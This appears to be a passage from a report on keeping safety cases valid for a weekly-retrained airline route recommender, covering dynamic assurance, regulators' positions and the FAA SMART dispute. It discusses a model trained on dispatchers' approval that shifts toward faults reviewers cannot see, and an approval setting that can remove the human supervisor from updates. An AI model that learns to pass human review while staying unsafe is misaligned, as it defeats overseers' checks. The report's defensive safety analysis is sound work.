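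| Routes pass 5 miles closer to storms than the frozen reference's | Safety manager | Halt further updates; experienced dispatchers review the changed routes | 3 days |
| Dispatchers catch fewer than 80% of planted faults | Head of dispatch | Reduce the number of recommendations per desk and arrange practice without the software | 1 week |
| The acceptance rate moves by 5 percentage points in a month | Head of dispatch | Break the figures down by type of route and reason; don't roll back on this evidence alone | 2 weeks |

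## Keeping the safety case valid as the model changes

Each alarm in that plan casts doubt on one of the airline's reasons for thinking the recommender safe. The airline needs to have written those reasons down to work out which still hold. Engineers do this in a **safety case**, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Hawkins (2025), in *Developing Compelling Safety Cases*, traces the practice to three British disasters: the Windscale reactor fire of 1957, the Flixborough factory explosion of 1974 and the Piper Alpha oil platform fire of 1988.

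### Claims, arguments and evidence

A **claim** is a statement that could turn out to be false, such as "flights on recommended routes land with at least 45 minutes of fuel". **Evidence** is a record that helps show whether the claim is true, here the fuel left at landing. The **argument** explains why the evidence supports the claim, and is the easiest part to leave out. For example, landing records from May support a claim about June only if delays in June are no longer than in May.

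Hawkins distinguishes two ways to challenge a safety case. A rebuttal is evidence that the claim is false, such as a flight that landed with 30 minutes of fuel. An undercutting challenge is a reason the evidence no longer supports the claim, even though the claim may still be true. A model update usually raises an undercutting challenge, because the existing evidence came from the previous version, even if the new one is safe.

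Hawkins's worked example of an insulin pump shows how much an ordinary safety case depends on the product staying the same. One challenge to the pump's safety case is that someone might alter the pump after it leaves the factory, so that it no longer matches the design document. The developers respond with tests showing that the pump is tamper-proof. That response isn't available for a retrained recommender, because the developer changes the product every week.

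The invented airline's main claim might be that this version is acceptably safe for recommending routes on its domestic flights, provided that a dispatcher decides on every route. The table lists the claims that support it.

| Supporting claim | Main evidence | After a weekly update |
|---|---|---|
| Routes that break the fixed limits never reach a dispatcher | Tests with known illegal routes | Survives if the update leaves the checker alone; rerun the connection tests |
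| No route takes effect until a dispatcher accepts it | Design and tests of the dispatch software | Survives if the update changes only the model |
| At most 1 in 1,000 recommendations is unsafe | Replay and expert review | Needs new evidence on the changed recommendations |
| The model handles rare weather at least as well as the frozen reference | Hidden regression set | Needs new evidence |
| Accepted routes don't together overfill a sector | Closed-loop simulation | Needs new evidence, and again when other airlines change their software |
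| Weather and traffic feeds are complete and current | Feed monitoring | Needs continuous evidence |
| Dispatchers catch at least 80% of unsafe recommendations | Planted routes | Needs continuous evidence, because the rate can fall without an update |

The first two claims remain valid because retraining can't change the checker or the dispatcher's authority. Run-time assurance therefore leaves less of the safety case to renew each week, but someone still has to confirm the conditions in the last column. For example, a release that changed the format in which the model sends routes to the checker could invalidate the first claim, even if every route stayed the same.

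The last claim is the hardest to renew. Detecting a fall in the catch rate with planted routes takes about four weeks, and the airline replaces the model four times in that period, so the evidence always comes from several versions. The airline therefore has to argue that this week's version makes the same kinds of mistake as the last few.

### From a fixed case to a live one

*Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) provides a process and a set of argument patterns for machine-learning components. The process has six stages, which cover scope, safety requirements, data, training, verification and deployment. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) applies AMLAS to a pedestrian emergency-braking system and reports that the process produces 34 pieces of safety evidence.

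AMLAS would help the airline turn each hazard into a requirement that engineers can test. For the hazard of too little fuel, they might require that the model underestimate the arrival delay by more than ten minutes on at most 2% of flights. They would then have to show that the training data include enough winter days for the model to meet this requirement.

*Assessing Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems* (2023) notes that AMLAS assumes offline supervised learning. That suits a forecasting module that learns from recorded delays, but not one that learns online or, like parts of Flyways, uses reinforcement learning. Repeating AMLAS in full for every weekly update would also mean producing 34 pieces of evidence each time, or almost 1,800 a year, so the developer needs to know which pieces an update has made obsolete.

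Traditional safety cases were not meant to change this often. In their talk *Dynamic Assurance Cases* (2023), Denney, Menzies and Pai summarise the traditional view that if engineers have to revise an argument once the system is in service, the argument was never valid. By that standard, a model retrained every week could not keep a valid safety case.

Ewen Denney, Ganesh Pai and Ibrahim Habli proposed an alternative in their 2015 paper *Dynamic Safety Cases for Through-Life Safety Assurance*. In a **dynamic safety case**, engineers keep checking their design-time assumptions while the system is in operation. Suppose the airline's fuel claim assumes that arrivals into New York wait 12 minutes on average. If the average rises to 18, the claim needs review even though the model hasn't changed. *Design-time Specification of DMSC in Support of Run-Time Safety Assessment* combines this approach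 with a modular safety case, which engineers divide into connected parts to handle complex, frequently changing systems.

Erfan Asaadi and colleagues extended the approach to autonomous systems with learned components in *Dynamic Assurance Cases* (2020). They added a system architecture to support such checks and broadened the aim from safety to justified confidence in what the system can do. For a route recommender, that could mean lowering the stated confidence in a storm route when two forecasts disagree. The dispatch software would be a natural place to show the lower confidence. *Dynamic Assurance of Autonomous Systems through Ground Control Software* (Sljivo, Mavridou and colleagues, 2024), from a similar NASA project, connects the assurance case to the software operators already use to monitor a remote vehicle.

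UL 4600, an American safety standard for autonomous products such as self-driving cars, requires a more specific link between claims and live data. According to *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (2024), it makes this link through **safety performance indicators**. Each is a measurement taken from the product during its lifetime, with a threshold that, if crossed, defeats a particular claim. The standard can be usefully applied by analogy to a recommender that a dispatcher supervises. For example, the share of planted faults that dispatchers catch is a safety performance indicator if falling below 80% defeats the claim about dispatchers, but the acceptance rate is not one because no safety claim fails when it changes.

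A single week's results can, by chance, hide a real fall in dispatchers' catch rate. If the true rate dropped to 75%, dispatchers would still catch at least 80% of a week's 50 planted routes about a quarter of the time. The airline should therefore judge this indicator on several weeks of results.

In *Identifying Run-time Monitoring Requirements for Autonomous Systems*, Hawkins and Ryan Conmy use the safety argument to identify what needs monitoring, whereas developers tend to monitor whatever is easy to count. Denney and Pai (2024), in *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance*, tie the measurements to the risk assessment behind a system's safeguards, which helps engineers judge how serious a change is. A seemingly modest fall in dispatchers' catch rate, from 90% to 80%, doubles the number of unsafe routes they miss.

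### A classifier that retrains itself

The approaches so far leave retraining to the developer. In *Assurance for Deployed Continual Learning Systems*, Goodman, O'Shea and colleagues (2023), a US Navy team, designed a system that automatically determines when to retrain. They hoped eventually to track activity on aircraft carrier decks by camera, but tested parts of the system on a much simpler task, recognising small grey images of handwritten digits that they had rotated.

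An ensemble of small neural networks, each trained on different images, produces candidate answers. Each answer has a set of trust scores, such as how closely the new image resembles the network's training images and how far the network's first choice outscores its second. Domain monitors detect unfamiliar images using autoencoders, which are networks trained to compress and rebuild images, and which rebuild unfamiliar ones badly. Another network, the manager, weights the ensemble's answers by their trust scores. If no answer is trustworthy enough, the manager signals that retraining is needed.

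A run-time monitor then compares the trust scores with the system's requirements and uses a stored test set to check for forgetting. It can warn users, start retraining or shut the system down. It has to rely on trust scores because the correct outputs for live images are unknown.

Each network has a reserved set of internal numbers and an active set that keeps learning. The active set can replace the reserved set only if it meets the safety and performance standards and a human supervisor approves. The reserved set must also either be failing those standards or, when a setting for maximising performance is on, be worse than the active set. Another setting turns off the need for human approval. An airline that copied this design should make whether each setting is on or off a claim in its safety case, because changing the approval setting once could remove the supervisor from every later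 update.

In the first experiment, Goodman and colleagues trained autoencoders on different ranges of rotation and found that errors grew as images moved further from the training range. The team then trained one network on 80 digits rotated by up to 10 degrees, with 20 more for validation, and tested it on 1,000 images. It correctly classified all the digits rotated by 10 to 20 degrees, but only 22% of those rotated by 90 to 120 degrees, where guessing would score about 10%.

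Retraining gave mixed results. The team trained an ensemble on digits rotated by up to 20 degrees, then gave it digits rotated further at each step. When the rotation grew by 10 degrees a step, retraining made no significant difference. In a second set of trials, which the paper describes as slower change, retraining with fast replacement of old data kept the system accurate well beyond its original range. The run-time monitor also raised an alarm at 50 to 60 degrees for the versions that replaced data slowly or never retrained. But the steps in this second set ranged from 5 to 20 degrees, so it is hard to tell how much of the difference is due to the speed of change. The team ran each set only three times.

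The framework also includes a certifier, which would predict whether the system will keep meeting its requirements. The certifier is the part closest to a safety case, but Goodman and colleagues left its evaluation to future work.

Routing is harder than recognising digits, partly because the best route can change while the inputs look the same, whereas a rotated 7 is still a 7. A domain monitor might detect Florida thunderstorms if the airline had previously flown only on the West Coast, but it would miss the withdrawn shortcut. Accepted routes also affect one another because they fill the same airspace, whereas labelling one digit doesn't affect the next image. The framework also adds images it has labelled confidently to its training data. Confidence tracked accuracy fairly well in the experiments, but a recommender that was confidently wrong about delays could be retrained on its own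 errors.

### Renewing the case after an update

Even when retraining works, it may not preserve safety. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of models that predict the consequences of actions, states: "Successful adaptation is not evidence that safety survived the update." It treats renewing assurance as a separate task from monitoring or adapting a model.

Suppose an update cuts the average error in predicted arrival delays from five minutes to four, but raises the share of flights whose delay the model underestimates by more than ten minutes from 2% to 4%. If the airline carries ten minutes of extra fuel to cover such errors, that margin now falls short twice as often. Wang and colleagues warn that a new prediction model can invalidate safety margins in this way. They recommend asking which test cases, limits and timing assumptions each change invalidates.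 They find little direct evidence so far that anyone can automate the renewal of the safety case for the models they survey.

How much of the safety case an update affects depends on what other modules rely on. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) argues that an update which keeps a component's agreed interface may need only local checks, while one that changes the boundary between components may invalidate several downstream claims. For example, the delay module's interface might specify a forecast in minutes, with a range that contains the actual delay 95% of the time. If a new version still meets that specification, engineers can retest the module without revising the fuel argument. If the new version's forecast also includes time spent circling before landing, which the fuel planner already adds, engineers need to recheck every claim that uses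 the forecast.

*Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (2025) describes ReASSURE, a method that finds the parts of a case that an update affects, then uses cost estimates assigned in advance to decide which evidence to renew first. At the invented airline, the connection tests might take minutes, the review of changed routes hours and the planted routes weeks. Quick tests can stop a bad update early, but the airline shouldn't go without other evidence just because it takes longer to gather.

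*Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026) calls the broader pattern "continuous recertification", in which monitoring can lead to new evidence and a new safety evaluation. The US defence framework of Kapusta and colleagues also requires reassessment at regular intervals, after major changes and whenever someone identifies an unexpected risk. It treats retraining as a modification that one person must request and another must review.

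The airline could apply this by giving every piece of evidence an expiry condition. The rare-weather tests might be valid for one version only, and the dispatcher tests for three months. If evidence expires before anyone renews it, the claim loses its support and the airline returns to the last version with a complete safety case. Without such a rule, staff under pressure to release an update could leave old evidence in place and promise to replace it later.

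### Paper safety

A completed safety case can still be worthless if it misses the main dangers. Royal Air Force Nimrod XV230 had a safety case when it caught fire in flight over Afghanistan on 2 September 2006, killing all 14 people on board. In *The Nimrod Review* (2009), Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the independent inquiry, called that safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish" and said it had missed the key dangers.

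Pennington's *Normalisation of Deviance* reports that people involved in the Nimrod's safety case had assumed the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown for decades. An airline whose recommender has run for 52 weeks without an accident could easily reason the same way, even though the current version has run for only a few days.

In a later speech, Haddon-Cave (2017) said that the military's safety cases had created a culture of "paper safety" that harmed real safety. Among other faults, they were too long, used obscure language, included too little input from operators and assumed from the start that the system was safe. His review recommended calling them "Risk Cases" instead. He objected to how people wrote safety cases rather than to having them, since he also concluded that a Nimrod case prepared with proper care would have saved the aircraft.

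Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, is more sceptical of the method itself. In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2016), she points out that certification schemes differ greatly in the evidence they demand, so a safety case isn't the only option. Her main objection, as Hawkins summarises it, is confirmation bias, because people who set out to show that a system is safe look for evidence that it is and tend to overlook evidence that it isn't. *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* (Hobbs, 2015) reports research suggesting that a case free of this bias is extremely difficult or even impossible to produce.

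Frequent retraining probably makes the bias worse. By week 30, the airline's engineers already have a written argument that the recommender is safe and only need to fill in the new figures, so few people would question the argument at that point.

In *Safety Cases*, Habli, Alexander and Hawkins reject some of the criticism of safety cases, such as the claim that developers write them only once the system is finished. They accept that confirmation bias is a credible worry. They also point out that nobody has established whether most safety activities work or are worth their cost, which makes it hard to show that any alternative would do better.

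Critics had suggested that safety cases draw regulators into the developer's way of thinking. Another reply is that every form of approval carries this risk. Ladkin (2014), in *NYTimes: The Next Accident Awaits*, a mailing-list discussion, asked why the engineers who approve civil aircraft designs didn't suffer badly from the same bias. The Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019 suggest that sometimes they do. Boeing's safety assessment had assumed that pilots would quickly recognise and correct the fault involved, and regulators approved the aircraft. This supports Ladkin's comparison but gives little reassurance about either method.

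### A green light on the wrong claim

Updating a safety case automatically reduces paperwork but can make a bad claim look well supported. Herd and Heinemann (2026), in *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments*, propose raising confidence in a claim while its indicators show no violations and promptly lowering it when a violation occurs. They demonstrate the method in a simulation of a driving aid that detects traffic cones at construction sites.

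**Subjective logic** divides confidence into belief, disbelief and uncertainty. Its usual counting rule is:

*belief = clean periods / (clean periods + violations + 2)*

After 52 weeks without a violation, belief in a claim would be 96%. A violation in week 53 would reduce it only to about 95%, which shows why Herd and Heinemann give violations a heavier penalty. But neither rule helps if the indicator can't detect the hazard, because belief then rises every week on evidence unrelated to the hazard.

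This could happen even with the planted routes. In the earlier example of training on dispatchers' approval, unsafe recommendations fell from 100 to 20 in every 100,000, but 10 of those 20 had faults that dispatchers couldn't see. Suppose the planted routes keep the old mix of nine visible faults to every hidden one. Dispatchers still catch 90% of the planted routes, so the indicator stays green. If captains catch nine in ten of the unsafe routes that dispatchers miss, the rate of unsafe flight plans in the safety case will be 1 in 500,000, a fifth of what it was before the update. But dispatchers actually miss 10 unsafe routes in every 100,000, as they did before, so the true rate is still 1 in 100,000.

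Calculating an overall level of confidence wouldn't reveal the mistake. *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* found little evidence that such calculations give trustworthy results in practice. People who propose these methods usually show one example with a plausible answer and don't test the method by experiment or against past cases.

### Making the case easier to refute

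To counter confirmation bias, Hawkins requires developers to look for reasons their claims might fail at each step of writing the safety case, and to record how they dealt with each one. In the pump example, the developers learn from experience with earlier pumps that patients can be allergic to the materials, a hazard missing from their list. They add it, along with a claim to cover it. An automatic indicator could not have found the missing hazard, because it monitors only claims that someone has already written.

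Independent reviewers then examine the case. The Nimrod shows that appointing a formal reviewer may not be enough. BAE Systems and a Ministry of Defence team drew up the aircraft's safety case with the defence company QinetiQ as independent adviser, according to the extract in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *The Nimrod Review*. At the invented airline, the reviewers should include working dispatchers and have the power to block an update. They could start by trying to construct an unsafe route that passes every test, since one such route would show a gap in the case.

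Claims should also be worded so that data can refute them. "The model handles storms safely" is too vague to refute. A better claim would be "Each month, at least 99% of flights on recommended routes stay 20 miles from where the storm actually was, and planned routes pass no more than 5 miles closer on average than the frozen reference's." Similarly, the claim about dispatchers should give separate catch rates for visible and hidden faults. In the example above, the rate for hidden faults would be zero, and the failure would be obvious. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026), a review of 112 studies, also recommends conditional claims that state the context and assumptions they depend on.

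The airline should decide in advance what happens when a claim fails. Otherwise, people who want to keep an update may be tempted to loosen the threshold. Loosening it should require the same separate approval as changing the fixed limits.

The airline can also test the safety case itself. Engineers could train a deliberately flawed version of the model, such as one trained without data from winter storms, and put it through the regression set, the replay and shadow mode without telling the people judging the results that it is flawed. Dispatchers would never see its routes. If the flawed version still produced a complete safety case, the airline would know that the case's claims or thresholds needed rewriting.

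## What aviation and other regulators accept

A complete safety case still has to convince someone outside the team that wrote it, which for software on board an aircraft means the regulator. The FAA certifies aircraft and licenses dispatchers, but it has no equivalent certificate for flight-planning software in an airline's office. Aviation authorities have written a good deal about AI since 2024, but mostly about its use in aircraft, and little of it settles whether an airline may retrain a route recommender every week.

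### Learned AI and learning AI

The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, a strategy dated July 2024, separates "learned AI", which stays fixed while in operation, from "learning AI", which keeps changing. A recommender that the developer retrains and releases as separate versions is therefore learned AI, however often that happens, while one that uses online learning is learning AI.

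The FAA allows developers to train a learned system further on data from service and deploy the result, but every new version needs its own safety assurance. The FAA accepts that this limits how often developers can update. By that standard, the invented airline would need to assure its recommender 52 times a year. The FAA wants assurance methods to include "sufficient and proportional strategies" for revisions. This suggests that a small update should need less work than a large one, but the FAA does not explain how to tell them apart.

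A learning system changes too quickly for anyone to assure each version separately. The FAA concludes that the developer would have to build assurance into the learning process or the operating environment, and that new regulations, such as recurrent certification, might be necessary. It gave this work a lower priority and expected it to remain at an early research stage for more than three years, until at least the second half of 2027.

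The roadmap covers AI in aircraft and related systems for use in flight. It mentions dispatch once, in a list of operations that AI can support, and it excludes using AI to make airspace use more efficient, which is most of SMART's purpose. The FAA planned a separate strategy for its wider activities, including air traffic control. The FAA's *Certification Research Plan for AI Applications* examines AI in the national airspace system, as Congress instructed in 2018. The agency found that existing software assurance practices did not consider how a model learns from data. The plan describes research to close that gap but gives SMART's developer no rule to follow.

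One part of the roadmap does suit route recommenders. The FAA wants companies to gain experience with AI whose failure would do little harm before they use AI for anything critical. A tool that only advises a licensed dispatcher is a reasonable place to start, provided someone records how the advice changes.

### Europe's proposals and the joint standard

EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, classifies AI systems by how much they leave to people. Level 1 systems assist a person, and Level 2 systems work with a person as a team. A recommender that proposes a route and waits for a dispatcher would normally be Level 1. EASA's concept paper gives guidance for both levels, but only for models that developers train in advance and freeze before approval. Waller's *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*, a November 2025 presentation, lists Issue 02, dated 6 March 2024, as the concept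 paper's current edition and includes an Issue 03 in EASA's plans for 2024 to 2027.

The concept paper is guidance, but EASA has also proposed its first regulation on AI, Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, which sets out detailed specifications for trustworthy AI. The proposal covers supervised and unsupervised learning at Levels 1 and 2, according to Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA’s first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation is now open*. EASA is firmer about online learning than the FAA. In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, EASA explains that the proposal prevents adaptive or continuous learning in safety-related AI systems.

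NPA 2025-07 is a generic framework, and EASA planned a second proposal in 2026 to apply it to particular areas of aviation. Neither proposal binds developers until the rules are final. Halldale lists air traffic management and flight operations among the areas that EASA's guidelines cover, so European rules could eventually cover both traffic-flow software and dispatch tools. A developer might still argue that a dispatch tool is not "safety-related" because a person makes the decision. A proposal limited to supervised and unsupervised learning would also exclude the reinforcement learning in parts of Flyways.

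European and US regulators are waiting for a technical standard, known as ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. A joint committee of two standards bodies, EUROCAE and SAE International, is writing it. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited comments on a draft in August 2025. That month, the committee (SAE G-34/EUROCAE WG-114, 2025) told an FAA meeting that it aimed to publish the standard in June 2026. It seems to have missed that date. EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), posted in June, still lists ED-324 as under development, and there is no sign that it has been published since.

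The committee has concentrated on models that engineers finish training before release, so the first edition is unlikely to help with online learning. The edition's title refers to aeronautical systems and equipment, which could include ground equipment for air traffic management but probably not an airline's planning software. A supporting report on reinforcement learning is due in June 2027, according to EUROCAE.

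The table summarises the position in December 2026.

| Document | Status | Online learning | Dispatch and traffic-flow software |
|---|---|---|---|
| FAA roadmap | Strategy with no legal force | Left to later research | Mentions dispatch; excludes efficient use of airspace |
| EASA concept paper, Issue 02 | Guidance | Not covered | Could guide developers of both |
| EASA NPA 2025-07 | Proposal | Would prevent it in safety-related systems | Depends on later rules for each area |
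| ED-324/ARP6983 | Apparently unpublished | Unlikely in the first edition | Possibly some traffic-flow systems; probably not dispatch tools |

None of these documents forbids the invented airline's weekly retraining, but under all of them, someone should assess each new version. EASA has since described this assessment in more detail in a 2026 paper for aviation authorities. It included performance monitoring and configuration control in AI assurance, and argued that a model's behaviour cannot be separated from the data and learning process behind it. A regulator who accepted that view would want to see an update's training data as well as its test results.

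### Does human review make extra oversight unnecessary?

Kwon reported that Phillip Buckendorf, the chief executive of Air Space Intelligence, argued that Flyways needs no additional FAA oversight because, with people still in the loop, the software only assists with an existing process. In the same article, Peng Wei, an engineering professor at George Washington University, thought that route planning probably draws less scrutiny than avionics would, because it isn't mission-critical and the FAA reviews the routes.

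The argument is strong. A regulator that already licenses the dispatcher and reviews the flight plan has several chances to stop a bad route, whatever its source. Dispatchers have always used forecasts, spreadsheets and advice from colleagues without the FAA certifying each one. Extra approvals would also take time, which could leave dispatchers with an outdated model.

Part 5 of the federal aviation regulations requires US airlines to run a safety management system, which includes analysing the risks when they introduce a new system or revise an existing one. The regulation doesn't mention retraining, so an airline could treat each model update as a revision that needs analysis, or it could analyse the recommender once and treat the updates as normal operation. Under the second reading, the invented airline wouldn't analyse the risks of any of its 52 updates a year.

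The weakness in Buckendorf's argument is the assumption that human reviewers will keep missing the same share of unsafe routes. In the earlier example, dispatchers and captains each missed one unsafe route in ten, and an unsafe flight plan got through about once every 100 days. Suppose that after two years of good advice from the software, dispatchers miss two in ten, and captains, who look at the same forecast, miss half of those. An unsafe plan would then get through every ten days, even though the software's error rate hasn't changed and a licensed person still approves every route.

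An update can also weaken dispatchers' review without anyone becoming careless, if it replaces errors that dispatchers can see with errors they can't. Training on dispatchers' approval tends to do this. So how much protection review provides depends on the model version and the dispatchers, and both change after the FAA has formed its view of the process.

Dispatchers also review individual routes rather than the model that recommends them. If an update changes 1% of the invented airline's recommendations, ten change each day across 50 desks. Each desk would get a changed recommendation about once every five days, with nothing to mark it as changed. A dispatcher could not recognise a pattern from that, and cannot see whether eight colleagues are accepting routes through the same sector.

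The FAA wrote in its roadmap that when automation takes over work people used to do, responsibility shifts from the operator to the system's designer. But US rules keep legal responsibility for a flight plan with the dispatcher and the captain. If dispatchers came to accept routes without checking them, the software would in effect choose the routes while the dispatcher remained answerable for them.

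Human review is therefore a good reason for lighter oversight than an autopilot needs, but only while someone measures whether the review works. Otherwise the airline is relying on an untested safeguard. An FAA inspector could check this without certifying the model, by asking the airline how many planted faults its dispatchers caught last quarter and which updates it released in that time.

### The dispute over SMART

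The FAA relies on much the same argument for SMART, which it both regulates and uses. Before the launch, its certification adviser Steve Fulton described a "bounded introduction" limited to traffic at 24,000 feet and above, according to CAPA's *US FAA remains on track for SMART software deployment* (2026). When limited operations began on 21 September 2026, officials stressed that FAA staff and local facility managers would review every suggestion, FedScoop reported. Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy has called the tool essentially "dumb AI".

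The controllers' union, the National Air Traffic Controllers Association, neither endorsed nor condemned SMART. In a statement quoted by NPR, it said it could not comment on how SMART would affect controllers' work because it had not been involved in the project. Dave Riley, a retired controller, played down fears of the software going rogue, since controllers would still keep aircraft apart, but he doubted that it would do much about the shortage of controllers.

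On 9 October, more than two dozen Democratic lawmakers sent the FAA a letter asking it to pause SMART and to answer their questions within ten days (Office of Rep. Ocasio-Cortez, 2026). They complained that they had seen no safety evaluation or testing reports, and that frontline staff had reportedly learned of the launch only days beforehand or not at all.

Several of the lawmakers' questions were about documents that should already exist. They asked whether the FAA had made a formal In-Service Decision, which authorises a system for operational use, and who had made it. They also asked for the signed Safety Risk Management Document, in which the FAA's air traffic organisation records a change's hazards and how it will control them. If the FAA had completed these steps, it could have answered by sending the documents. They asked separately how the FAA had validated the models' accuracy,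 including in severe weather, with degraded data and during outages.

They also asked whether the FAA records which recommendations staff accept or override, and whether staff can still override one after local managers have accepted it. These records are essential to the FAA's argument. Without them, nobody can tell whether reviewers are catching bad advice or approving everything, and nobody would notice a later rise in overrides.

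The lawmakers also asked about OMB memorandum M-25-21, issued by the White House budget office in 2025 to govern federal agencies' use of AI. It lists "traffic control systems and other systems controlling physical transit" as high-impact. An agency using high-impact AI must test it before deployment, complete an impact assessment with independent review, and train the operators. It must also keep monitoring the system after deployment, which matters most for a model that may change. The lawmakers asked for evidence of these steps, or for a written decision that SMART was not high-impact.

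The FAA might have grounds for such a decision. The memorandum defines high-impact AI as AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect rights or safety. The agency could argue that the judgment of its specialists and local managers is the principal basis, and that SMART's output is only an input to it. The strength of that argument would again depend on how often they depart from the recommendation.

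Four days later, 23 Democrats on the House transportation committee asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, to investigate SMART and the larger system it belongs to. MeriTalk reports that they wanted the GAO to examine the FAA's risk assessments, its testing and certification plans, continuous monitoring, and whether it had measurable standards for safety and reliability. The request set no deadline. An audit could establish what the FAA did, but the GAO can only recommend changes and cannot suspend the tool.

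On the day SMART launched, Representative Don Beyer of Virginia called for the FAA to suspend it. A conversation with FAA Administrator Bryan Bedford eased some of his worries, according to FedScoop's *House Democrats push FAA to pause AI tool deployed in DC airspace*. Beyer still signed the October letter and asked for independently verified testing and feedback from controllers.

Ryan reported that the FAA expanded SMART nationwide on 10 November, 50 days into what lawmakers understood to be a 90-day evaluation ending on 20 December.

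Expanding early does not prove that SMART is dangerous, and a wider trial collects evidence faster and covers more kinds of weather. But the FAA lost its best comparison, because after 10 November every en route centre had SMART. If the FAA meant to use the evaluation to decide whether to expand, it made that decision before the evaluation had finished.

Twenty-four House Democrats wrote again on 24 November, asking for the validation data by the end of the month. They also cited reports that the FAA may have retaliated against employees who raised concerns about the pace of the rollout. Those reports are unproven, but if true they would matter a great deal for safety, because the specialists who use SMART every day are likely to notice a bad pattern first. The FAA declined to comment and said it would respond to the lawmakers directly, according to CNA's *US lawmakers raise alarm at FAA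 decision to deploy aviation AI tool*.

The lawmakers linked their concerns to a nationwide ground stop of nearly five hours on 13 November, three days after the expansion. AVweb's *Lawmakers Question FAA’s Nationwide AI Rollout* reports that the FAA blamed a telecommunications failure and said SMART did not contribute, because the platform does not feed information directly into the air traffic control system. Nothing published contradicts that, so the ground stop is not evidence against SMART.

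The closest thing to a public reply came on 1 December, when Bedford appeared before the House aviation subcommittee. MeriTalk's *FAA Chief Says SMART Tool Is Still in Validation* reports that he told members the FAA was still validating the tool with airlines. He said the agency had expanded SMART because airlines and others wanted to test it on routes outside the Washington area, and that the tool ran separately from the systems controllers use. To illustrate its value, he described a storm that moved faster than the FAA's weather picture showed and forced 19 flights bound for Reagan National to divert. He said SMART's forecasts could have helped planners route around the storm, though this was his judgment rather than a test result.

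Representative Hank Johnson pressed Bedford for the benchmarks that would show SMART was ready to expand. Bedford replied that the FAA had embedded a safety officer in the project and repeated that the tool was separate from controllers' systems, but named no benchmarks. Representative Rick Larsen, the committee's senior Democrat, said that labour groups should be agreeing with the FAA's assurances if they were true, but were saying the opposite. The subcommittee could not ask a union witness about this because Bedford was the only witness listed in the House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee's *Examining the Delivery of the Brand-New Air Traffic Control System (BNATCS)*.

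No written FAA reply to any of the letters had become public by then. Democrats wrote all the letters, and party politics may have influenced their tone, but a signed risk document or a list of benchmarks would answer most of the questions whatever the motive. The letter of 9 October asks about testing and the 90-day evaluation as if SMART were a finished product. It leaves out the important questions of whether the developer will retrain the models and who would approve a new version.

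### Approving updates in advance

Medical regulators faced this question sooner, because companies want to improve software that helps doctors read scans or monitor patients. Under older US rules, a significant change to a device could require a new submission to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). A company that wanted to retrain its software several times a year would have spent much of its time waiting for the agency's decisions.

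The FDA's **predetermined change control plan** is the best-developed example of a pre-agreed change plan. The company submits the plan with the device. If the FDA authorises both, the company can later make the changes described in the plan without a new submission, as long as it follows the plan's methods. Congress wrote this into law in December 2022, and the FDA finalised its guidance for AI-enabled software two years later.

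A plan has three parts. The first describes the modifications, in enough detail for the company to test each one. It also states whether the company will make them automatically or by hand, and whether every user will receive the same version.

The second part is the modification protocol, which explains how the company will develop and test each change. It covers the data, the retraining method, the performance tests with their pass marks, and the procedure for releasing the update and telling users. If a modification fails its tests, the company can't release it under the plan.

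The third part is an impact assessment. For each modification, the company compares the changed device with the unchanged one and explains the benefits, the risks and how the protocol controls those risks. It must also consider how the changes affect one another and their combined effect. OpenAI's update to GPT-4o showed why the combined effect matters, since each of its changes had looked beneficial on its own.

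The FDA used an intensive-care monitor to illustrate the idea in a 2019 discussion paper. The software analyses a patient's heart signal, blood pressure and blood oxygen, and sounds an alarm when the patient becomes unstable. The company plans to retrain it to give fewer false alarms without missing more real ones, and an update that does this falls within the plan. If the company then finds that the retrained model can also predict instability 15 minutes ahead, an update that adds this prediction falls outside the plan, even if the prediction is accurate, because doctors would be using the device for something the FDA has not reviewed.

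The law also guards against bio-creep, the gradual decline that can occur when each product only has to match the last. US companies often get a device cleared by showing that it is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. If the older device has a change plan, the company must compare its new device with the version the FDA originally reviewed, not one changed later under the plan.

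In February 2020 the FDA authorised Caption Guidance, software that helps medical staff without specialist training take ultrasound images of the heart. The agency later highlighted the company's use of a change plan for future modifications, and it has since authorised plans for other devices. These cases show that a regulator can review and accept a plan, but they are much weaker evidence that the resulting updates are safe. Companies document those updates in their own records and do not submit each one for review, so outsiders can more easily find out that a plan exists than what the company has done under it.

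A company can test a new scan-reading model on stored images with known diagnoses, and reading one patient's scan doesn't change the next patient's. Route recommenders lack this advantage, so a plan for routing can't rely on stored answers alone and has to add limits on congestion and feedback.

### The EU AI Act on continued learning

Two articles of the European Union's AI Act take a similar approach. Article 15(4) covers the design of high-risk AI systems that continue to learn after they enter service. Developers must eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk of feedback loops, in which biased outputs influence the inputs for later operation, and take suitable measures against any that remain. A recommender that learned to prefer a route because it had shown that route most often would be a clear example.

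Under Article 43(4), a high-risk system needs a new conformity assessment, the check that it meets the Act's requirements, after any substantial modification. For a system that continues to learn, changes do not count as substantial if the developer determined them in advance, had them assessed at the start and recorded them in the technical documentation. This resembles the FDA's plan, but the Act gives much less detail about what the developer must write down.

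Suppose a developer's documentation states that the recommender will retrain every week on accepted routes. The resulting changes might need no new assessment under Article 43(4), because the developer had described them in advance. But if the retraining gradually concentrated traffic on a few corridors, the developer could still be in breach of Article 15(4).

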